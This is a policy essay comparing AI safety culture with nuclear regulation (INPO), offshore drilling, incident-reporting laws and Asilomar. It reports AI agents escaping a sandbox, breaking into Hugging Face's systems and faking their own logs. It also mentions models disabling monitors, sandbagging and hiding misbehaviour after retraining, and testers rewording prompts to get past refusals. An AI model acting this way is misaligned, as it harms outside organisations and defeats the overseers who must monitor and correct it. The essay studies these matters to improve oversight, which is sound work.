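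The hardest step is estimating how likely a precursor was to lead to a catastrophe. Suppose an analyst drew an event tree for the loss of control over an AI system: an agent leaves its sandbox, its developer doesn't notice in time, the agent gets into outside systems, people fail to stop it there, and it does irreversible harm. At Hugging Face the first three steps happened, but the fourth did not, because the company's own staff stopped the agents. For a reactor, the analyst would estimate the remaining chance of catastrophe by looking up the failure rate of the backup pump. Here that chance depends on the agents' goal and how capable they were. They were trying to get the answers to a test. One could reasonably say that the world came nowhere near a catastrophe, or that only the triviality of the goal prevented a much worse outcome. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the attack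 as a one-off that resulted from unusual testing of an unreleased model, while other executives and researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour.

Unlike other accident investigators, AI developers can run an accident again. Nobody can restore the Macondo well to its state on 20 April 2010 and see how often it blows out. An AI company that has kept the model, the task and the settings can repeat the run a thousand times in a better sandbox, with a monitor switched on, and count how many of the attempts the monitor catches. That would give measured frequencies for the early branches of the event tree. The frequencies would apply only to that model, and only if it behaved in the reruns as it had the first time, but that is still more than reactor engineers had in 1975. Nobody should try to measure the later branches by experiment, because in those an AI does irreversible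 harm in the outside world.

### What the reporting laws have produced

Better statistics need a steady supply of reports, and three American states have passed laws that require them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names California, New York and Illinois. California's, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Four kinds of event qualify:

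- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

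A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody died or was injured, so only the last item could have applied. There was some case for applying it, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the developer would also have had to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to make that judgement.

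Reactor operators in the United States have a much lower reporting threshold. They must send the NRC a written report on any unplanned emergency shutdown, normally within 60 days, even if everything worked and the plant was running again the next morning. Most of these reports describe nothing alarming, but they are useful because there are many of them and the NRC also knows how many hours each reactor ran.

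SB 53 was not designed to produce that kind of data. The reporting form must cover the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not cover how many runs or users the model had. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, and the state's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. So the public has no statistics from the law's first year, and may not learn much from the first summary, because a count of zero could mean that the year was safe, that the threshold was too high or that companies didn't report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying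 with the law.

New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until August 2026. The Act doesn't require the office to publish the reports, and no count based on them appears to have been made public.

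Supporters of California's approach see it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes this case for SB 53 but adds that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier California bill, now wants the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework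 is getting even stronger*, 2026), but are not yet law.

A lower threshold would produce more reports, but analysts would also need to know which safeguards failed and which held. That information is missing even for the best-documented incident so far. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let them review only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

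## Competition between developers, and how nuclear operators came to police one another

OpenAI could keep METR and Redwood Research away from its safeguards because it had invited them and could set the terms. American nuclear operators gave up most of that freedom after Three Mile Island, when they began letting engineers from other companies inspect and grade their plants. They had an advantage over AI developers because they hardly competed with one another. Oil companies do compete, and their attempt to copy the arrangement after Macondo went less well.

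### How INPO works

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island called for stricter regulation and told nuclear operators to set and police their own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes INPO in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

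INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant, and took another week or two to write and review their report. They watched operators handle emergencies on a simulator and, where possible, watched the plant start up or shut down. INPO avoided writing the report as a checklist so that plants would not aim merely to satisfy the list.

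Each site got a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner for the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

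The public never saw the grades, so people living beside a plant graded 4 didn't know its grade. But a plant manager has less reason to hide a problem from inspectors who won't publish it. INPO passed useful lessons to all its members after removing the site's name.

Grades also affected what plants paid for insurance. Nuclear plants insure against on-site damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged well-run plants less. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have lost its coverage. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls INPO membership voluntary only in theory.

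The NRC backed this system with its power to close plants. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular sites. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. Further inspections, meetings and letters did not satisfy them. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's inspectors had been complaining for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, though the industry remembers Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's influence.

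Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the thirty years after INPO's founding. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether a body the industry funds can be impartial.

### Hostages of each other

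The standard account of INPO's success is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews. Rees describes the state of safety before Three Mile Island as appalling, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". After the accident, the utilities saw that another one at any plant could put them all out of business, so each had a stake in how the others ran their reactors. Rees calls what followed communitarian regulation, in which executives and operators came to share an idea of how to run a plant responsibly and cared about their standing among their peers.

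Devanney adds a financial reason. The Price-Anderson Act limits operators' liability and requires all the utilities to contribute to compensation after a large nuclear accident, so in effect they insure one another.

The utilities also had little to lose by sharing. Most were regulated monopolies in 1979, so a company in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to stop a valve from sticking without losing customers. It could also usually recover the cost of its own improvements through the prices its regulator approved. Monopoly may have mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going, since many reactors have sold their power in competitive markets since about 2000 and the utilities have remained members. Even in those markets, one plant's electricity is the same as another's, so owners have little reason to keep better maintenance routines secret.

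### The attempt offshore

In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission proposed a similar body for offshore drilling. The industry could afford one, and the Macondo blowout had shown that one company's accident could hurt all the others, because the government responded by suspending deepwater drilling. The government also had unusual power, since it manages the seabed for the public and could have made membership a condition of drilling there.

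*Changing Business as Usual* also sets out how the industries differ:

- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Rigs move, and companies keep introducing new equipment.
- Drilling involves everyone from global oil companies to small independents, which makes it harder to agree on anything. The nuclear industry had also been fragmented before its accident, though.
- Inspectors on loan from a competitor might see confidential technology. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "Safety is not proprietary", but he seemed to favour borrowing INPO's principles more than its whole method.
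- Executives wanted assurances that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The Oil & Gas Journal remarked that regulated utilities have less to fear from antitrust law.

The commission's firmest advice was to keep the new body apart from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes the offshore industry's technical standards and also lobbies for the industry. One industry representative said that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". API had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every offshore company to have a complete safety management system.

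The offshore oil and gas industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute (API) in 2011 (API, 2020). Five years later, a committee of the National Academies called for an independent safety organisation "with no advocacy role" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, 2016). The committee suggested separating the Center from API and requiring everyone in offshore oil and gas to join, according to WorkBoat. The Center's director replied that it already ran several of the programmes the committee wanted and would love everybody to be a member (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

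The Center has still been useful. It accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management systems, and its members account for about 75 per cent of the hours worked offshore, according to World Oil (2022). Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation, credits it with improving those systems and spreading good practice, but says it has fallen short in gathering the data needed to judge safety. In 2023 another National Academies report found that companies in the Gulf of Mexico had improved their risk management considerably but unevenly (World Oil, *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*, 2023). According to Safety+Health, the report found "little evidence" that the industry was working together on safety culture, which was what the commission had most wanted from it.

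Offshore drilling differed from nuclear power in so many ways that we can't tell from this case which differences mattered most. But some of them were choices. Drilling for oil didn't require the industry to put its safety body inside its lobbying group, and the government could have used its leases to make companies join.

### Proposals for an AI counterpart

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary schemes can make AI safer without overburdening companies, because the companies have the expertise. Most of their recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up in 2023 to share research and good practice. Sharing research is much less intrusive than it would be to have 20 engineers from rival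 companies inspect OpenAI for two weeks.

David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed a closer copy of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He separates two jobs of regulation, learning about new risks and punishing offenders, and thinks INPO succeeded by sticking to the first. He would begin with the few big companies in the United States that control most of the frontier market. He acknowledges that they won't want to lend out their best engineers or let their intellectual property leak, so he would hire engineers who worry about alignment and pay them well. INPO also paid industry salaries for the same reason.

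In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj applies Rees's phrase to AI developers. Three Mile Island helped cut American support for nuclear power from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, and he expects one bad AI accident to damage the whole industry in the same way. He wants companies to evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely and agree on capabilities that nobody should build, with the state ready to enforce this. He admits that the scheme could turn into a cartel or a public relations exercise.

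| Condition | Nuclear power after 1979 | Offshore drilling after 2010 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident threatens all | Yes | For a time, through the drilling ban | Possibly |
| Sharing costs little | Yes | No, because of trade secrets | No, because training methods are worth billions |
| Sites are easy to compare | Mostly | No | Partly, but models change every few months |
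| A bad grade costs money | Yes, through insurance | No grades like INPO's | No grades yet |
| A national regulator can stop the work | Yes | Yes | Not in the United States |
| The safety body is separate from the lobby | Yes | No | No such body yet |
| Everyone belongs | Yes | No | No |

Bhardwaj's argument depends mostly on the first condition, but he uses "hostages" for two different fears. Utilities feared an accident at another utility, which gave them a reason to inspect one another. AI developers also fear that a rival will get ahead, which gives them a reason to hurry. Bhardwaj describes this second fear when he says that one reckless company may push the others to follow.

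Suppose there are five developers, and a safety pause costs a company $2 billion, including $1.5 billion in business that moves to its rivals. Each company's pause also makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth $0.5 billion to each of the five. A company that pauses alone loses $2 billion and gains $0.5 billion, so it won't pause. If all five pause, no business moves to rivals, so each company loses only $0.5 billion and gains $2.5 billion. But any one of them would do even better by taking the other four's customers while they pause, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. Monopoly utilities did not risk losing customers to rivals.

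The first condition is also weaker in AI than Bhardwaj suggests. After the incidents of 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If customers and courts, like the attorney general, blame only the company responsible for an accident, its rivals may gain from the accident and have less reason to prevent it.

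Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be the lack of a government that can credibly threaten to step in. The Peach Bottom case suggests he is right to worry, but he may overstate how weak the government is, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the US administration asked it to. But officials lack the kind of settled legal power to stop a release that the NRC has over a reactor.

In a small-scale exercise in the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for bad behaviour and published what they found. The models were already on sale, so neither company revealed how it trained them or risked delaying a release. The exercise was narrower than INPO's inspections, which cover far more than a customer could see.

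### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the condition itself refers to competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and leave the world no safer. But every developer can make that argument about the others, and if they all believe it, none of them will stop.

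Both companies did stop some work later that year, after their agents had got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, until 1 October.

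A company can therefore pause briefly even under heavy competition. These pauses cost less than a reactor shutdown, though, because the companies kept selling their existing models. OpenAI even launched its dots agents on 29 September, during a pause in training. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice. In each case the company was responding to problems with its own models while the public was watching. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if it had to keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

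### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier development. As a first step he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with about the same access as an employee. A company can take that step without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators.

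Within a week Anthropic had signed up the consulting firm Accenture, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). The combined total is at least $400 million a year, about four times INPO's 2010 budget, so a lack of money probably won't prevent an AI counterpart. In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and that there is no settled way of paying for them. INPO charges every utility by its number of reactors, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the one it is inspecting.

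OpenAI announced a narrower version on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The research group Transluce will have people on site for six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, where a task calls for them.

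Six people working for four months put in roughly 100 person-weeks, about what an INPO team of 20 puts into a plant. The bigger difference is who decides what they may examine. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The assessors can publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information, and Apollo kept the right to explain publicly how its work was limited.

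thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. They do. Even so, the public will learn things from these reports that INPO would have kept private.

Embedded evaluators still lack INPO's way of dealing with competition. Victor describes them as doing a similar job without the necessary independence. They also report on one company at a time, to that company and the public. Nobody gathers the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and tells them which company has the worst safety practices. Shortly after the companies made their promises, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations might achieve little if the findings had little influence on decisions. INPO's findings have influence because other executives, an insurer and the NRC may act on them.

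### The White House accord

An agreement between companies goes less far. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also doesn't specify what auditors must test.

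On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). No deadline had therefore passed by early December.

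The 2011 commission gave an example of how this can go wrong. In 2004 American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged their mortgage investments, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission closed the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The accord is stricter in one way, since it calls for an outside auditor. Washington was also considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would bring the accord closer to what INPO had, though companies would still be checked by an auditor they hire and pay rather than by their peers.

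### Pressure without a rival

Companies can hurry even without a competitor. BP had leased the Macondo well, and no rival was racing it there, but on the day of the explosion the well was almost six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. The commission found that officials at BP and its two main contractors made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, an engineer who had worked on one of BP's North Sea platforms told the commission that BP pursued savings so fiercely there that people often ended up taking risks, although nobody had told them to.

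An AI developer would therefore still face deadlines and costs if its competitors disappeared, and an agreement to slow down would not remove those pressures. Competition adds another reason to hurry. BP could have spent another day testing its cement, at a known price, and still had the oil to extract, whereas an AI company that takes another month may lose customers to its competitors.

Competitive pressure may also be spreading from AI to nuclear power. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is loosening nuclear regulation. They point to a May 2025 presidential order directing the NRC to reconsider long-standing assumptions about radiation risk, and to changes that reduce the regulator's independence. Officials justified these measures partly by the need to win an AI race. Guerra and Khlaaf also fear that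 AI companies' investments in nuclear firms will create conflicts of interest and harm safety culture at the plants.

They have better evidence for the pressure than for the harm. The orders and investments are real, but electricity shortages and a general dislike of regulation may have led to similar changes without AI, and those changes have not caused a reactor accident. If they are right, INPO will lose some of its backing just as AI companies consider copying it, and its complaints about another plant like Peach Bottom could go unheeded for longer than two years.

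### Who gets hurt

Nine of the 11 men who died on the Deepwater Horizon worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. Nuclear plant staff work beside the reactor, and many live nearby. AI developers' mistakes have mostly hurt other people. Hugging Face's staff had to fight off OpenAI's agents, and the 53 images those agents put online came from ChatGPT users. An AI disaster that killed its developers would probably kill many other people too. So the developers have no more to fear than anyone else, and their salaries and shares depend on the work continuing.

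Danger to oneself is a weak protection, so this is a smaller disadvantage for AI than it looks. When researchers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon at Transocean's request five weeks before the explosion, some 46 per cent of those surveyed thought that colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. From 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Crews in both places presumably cared equally about staying alive, and the commission put the difference down to regulation and company culture.

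Workers also need to be able to report dangers safely. Three safety employees at OpenAI lost their jobs in the autumn of 2026 and afterwards said they feared the company was backing away from its promise on evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The dismissals don't prove retaliation, but colleagues may well hesitate to talk to an assessor.

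Nobody expected a utility's chief executive to stand next to the reactor, but INPO put his standing among his peers at risk and, at Peach Bottom, his job. An AI counterpart to INPO could do the same for executives who will never be near the harm. It could also include people who have been near it. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about having the company become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

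### What would show that competition can be contained

The strongest evidence would be a developer twice in a row holding back a finished model because outsiders objected, while a competitor released a similar one. OpenAI partly met this standard with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it acted on the results of its own tests rather than on outside objections.

Failing that, people can watch who sees the auditors' reports under the accord. If each report stays with the company that paid for it, the accord is an ordinary audit scheme. If all six chief executives read one another's results, with trade secrets removed, they will have copied the part of INPO that made utilities care about each other's reactors. An insurer, a cloud provider or a large customer could add to the pressure by charging more or refusing to deal with a company after a bad report.

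Agreements to slow down have to be judged separately, because INPO never asked the whole nuclear industry to produce less at the same time. AI companies that agreed to delay their models might be breaking antitrust law, and would need a government to permit the agreement as well as enforce it. They would also have to include developers in China, or convince themselves that they could delay without those developers.

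The opposite result would also be easy to recognise. A developer might use a rival's safety pause to win over the rival's customers, without complaint from the accord's other signatories. Another company might rewrite its safety policy, as Anthropic did in February, so that what it does in an emergency depends on how far behind its competitors are.

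## Whether a culture beyond compliance can form without an agreed account of the hazard

Even a developer without rivals would have to decide what its staff should watch for. The first obstacle Manheim identifies is that safety culture usually requires people to agree about the risks. People on a drilling rig agree because they all fear a blowout. AI experts disagree about whether AI poses a comparable danger, so a sceptic may conclude that AI companies can build only a compliance culture.

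### From the rule to the hazard

The sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. To do more than a rule requires, people must know what the rule is for.
2. To know what it is for, they need a hazard theory, an agreed account of what can go wrong.
3. AI experts share no hazard theory.
4. So when an AI company asks for extra effort, its staff put it into whatever they can show, such as more tests and longer reports.

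Suppose a company requires its testers to ask each new model 500 questions about dangerous chemistry. One tester thinks the danger is a terrorist looking for a recipe, so she rewords the questions to get past the model's refusals. Another worries that models might hide what they can do, so he checks whether the model is getting easy questions wrong on purpose. A third thinks the danger is exaggerated, so when his manager wants extra effort, he asks 1,000 questions instead of 500, which makes the report look more thorough.

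People can sometimes go beyond a rule without knowing its purpose, though. A technician who reports a stiff valve handle only has to remember how it felt last month. OpenAI's testers likewise sensed that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off. Knowing the purpose matters more after someone notices an oddity, when it helps people decide whether the oddity needs a ten-minute check or a shutdown.

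A company can use a hazard theory that the rest of its field doesn't share, by hiring people who fear the same things and training the rest. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company's theory is any good, though. Agreement doesn't make a theory right, either. The people in charge at Fukushima agreed on a wave height that was far too low.

Without an agreed account of the hazard, people may plausibly put extra effort into work they can show, but they can also do this when the hazard is well known. BP's managers knew that refineries explode, yet they relied on injury rates before the Texas City disaster. No study appears to have measured where AI companies' extra effort goes.

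### What the experts disagree about

Better evidence that AI experts share no hazard theory comes from the figures many of them have given for "p(doom)", slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses ranging from zero (Yann LeCun) to about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). The numbers come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. They are personal judgements, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for making them.

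A single number doesn't show what people disagree about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of the statements, slightly shortened, had these results:

| Statement | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
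|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
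| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field sorts the answers into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that the risks are overstated and that people can switch off a misbehaving system. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives.

The averages suggest a narrower dispute, since the three groups nearly agree on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves but differ widely on whether people could turn them off anyway. The second question is partly about shutdown procedures, which a company can test. Industry respondents were the most likely of the three groups to call catastrophic risks overstated, but also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. So people can support safety work without accepting the most frightening account of the danger.

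The survey is weak evidence. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 per cent replied, perhaps those with the strongest interest in the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

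Field thinks unfamiliarity explains part of the disagreement. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. But the concern may come first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to study the theory. Learning the theory also won't persuade someone who thinks it is wrong.

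### Signs that both sides would act on

Two works from 2025 set out the camps' views in full. In the essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They think people can keep control of it with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives an AI goals that nobody chose. They expect an AI much smarter than people to pursue those goals in ways that kill everyone, and they want an international ban on building one.

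A safety culture has to turn such views into decisions about particular events. The entries below follow from the general arguments of the two works, but any of the four writers might object to a particular entry.

| Warning sign | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's computers | Act: repair the controls and limit access | Act: stop building stronger models |
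| A model disables its monitor or falsifies a log | Act: treat it as a serious engineering fault | Act: treat it as a sign of goals nobody chose |
| A bank lets AI refuse loans and nobody checks the refusals | Act | Minor by comparison |
| A model becomes much better at AI research | Wait for effects outside the laboratory | Act |
| After retraining, a model stops misbehaving in tests | Mildly reassuring | Possibly worse, since it may have learned to hide |

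Both sides would also act on stolen model weights, an unanswered alarm or a manager who punishes staff for reporting a fault. These examples are enough to start with, and a company that employed people from both sides could expect all of them to report such events and look for similar ones.

Experts who disagree about the hazard could investigate an incident together but would disagree about what the fix had achieved. If engineers find the hole in a sandbox and close it, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor may be satisfied, but a reader of Yudkowsky and Soares will say that the agent wanted to get out and still does. These experts can therefore share a habit of noticing trouble, but they will find it much harder to agree on a rule for stopping, a decision that puts money at stake.

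### Asilomar

When biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s, they faced a new hazard with no accident or settled theory to guide them. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to link genes from bacteria with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, another biologist, phoned him to object, because he feared the genes might end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

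In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a pause in some of this research. About 150 molecular biologists then met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admit that participants assessed the risks differently and that estimating them would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They agreed to match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk anyway:

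- Minimal risk: laboratory coats, and no eating or smoking.
- Low risk: restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray, and no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth.
- Moderate risk: gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria or viruses that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
- High risk: airlocks, showers on the way out, and filtered or incinerated exhaust air.

They deferred some experiments, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs. They also asked each scientist to go beyond compliance by judging whether an experiment needed more protection than the guidelines suggested.

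The biologists disagreed about how likely harm was, but they largely agreed on how it would happen. An altered organism would have to get out of the laboratory, survive, and infect something. That gave everyone a reason to value a barrier or a weakened bacterium, however likely they thought disaster was. So Asilomar supports a milder version of the sceptic's argument, in which people need to agree on the steps that lead to harm but not on the probabilities. AI companies have such an account for an agent that escapes from its sandbox, but not for a model that customers trust and that slowly turns out to be pursuing other goals.

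Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the agreement was followed by about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to get the research banned in court. He headed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, for most of that time. The feared infections did not appear, and the NIH later relaxed its rules. Berg and colleagues had allowed for such changes by recommending that protection start high and be adjusted as knowledge improved.

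The scientists depended on public grants, published their results, and had no product to sell, since their method had no practical use yet. They did compete, and Fredrickson says that many cared more about staying ahead than about handling germs properly. But a biologist could learn what she wanted from a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, whereas an AI company that weakened its model in the same way would have a worse product.

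### Experiments on dangerous viruses

Disagreement about the hazard lasted in gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a germ so that it can do something new. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to know which mutations to look for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would get out or that somebody would copy it.

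Flu researchers paused such experiments voluntarily for about a year from January 2012. The US government stopped funding some of them in October 2014, resumed in December 2017 with a review of each project, and stopped again under a presidential order in May 2025.

Both sides have tried to calculate the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records showing about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, and estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory does this work. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory's precautions made the records irrelevant, and calculated less than one infection in 33 billion years. His figure is millions of times lower than theirs, although both sides agreed on the steps by which a laboratory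 accident could lead to an outbreak and had real accidents to count.

A common account of the steps was therefore enough for agreement on containment, but not on whether the work should go ahead. Nobody proposed handling the altered virus on an open bench, and people who thought the danger tiny still wore respirators. Agreement about a hazard doesn't guarantee good habits, though. Experts agree that smallpox virus is dangerous, yet in 2014 staff clearing a storage room on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of it.

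The government could interrupt this research by withholding money, but it could not do that to a self-funded laboratory. A frontier AI developer is self-funded, so in a dispute like this one the company would make the decision.

### Reactors before the calculations

Early reactor builders took precautions 25 years before anyone published a full estimate of how likely an accident was. In 1950 an American government committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed a rule for how far people should live from a reactor:

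distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts of heat)

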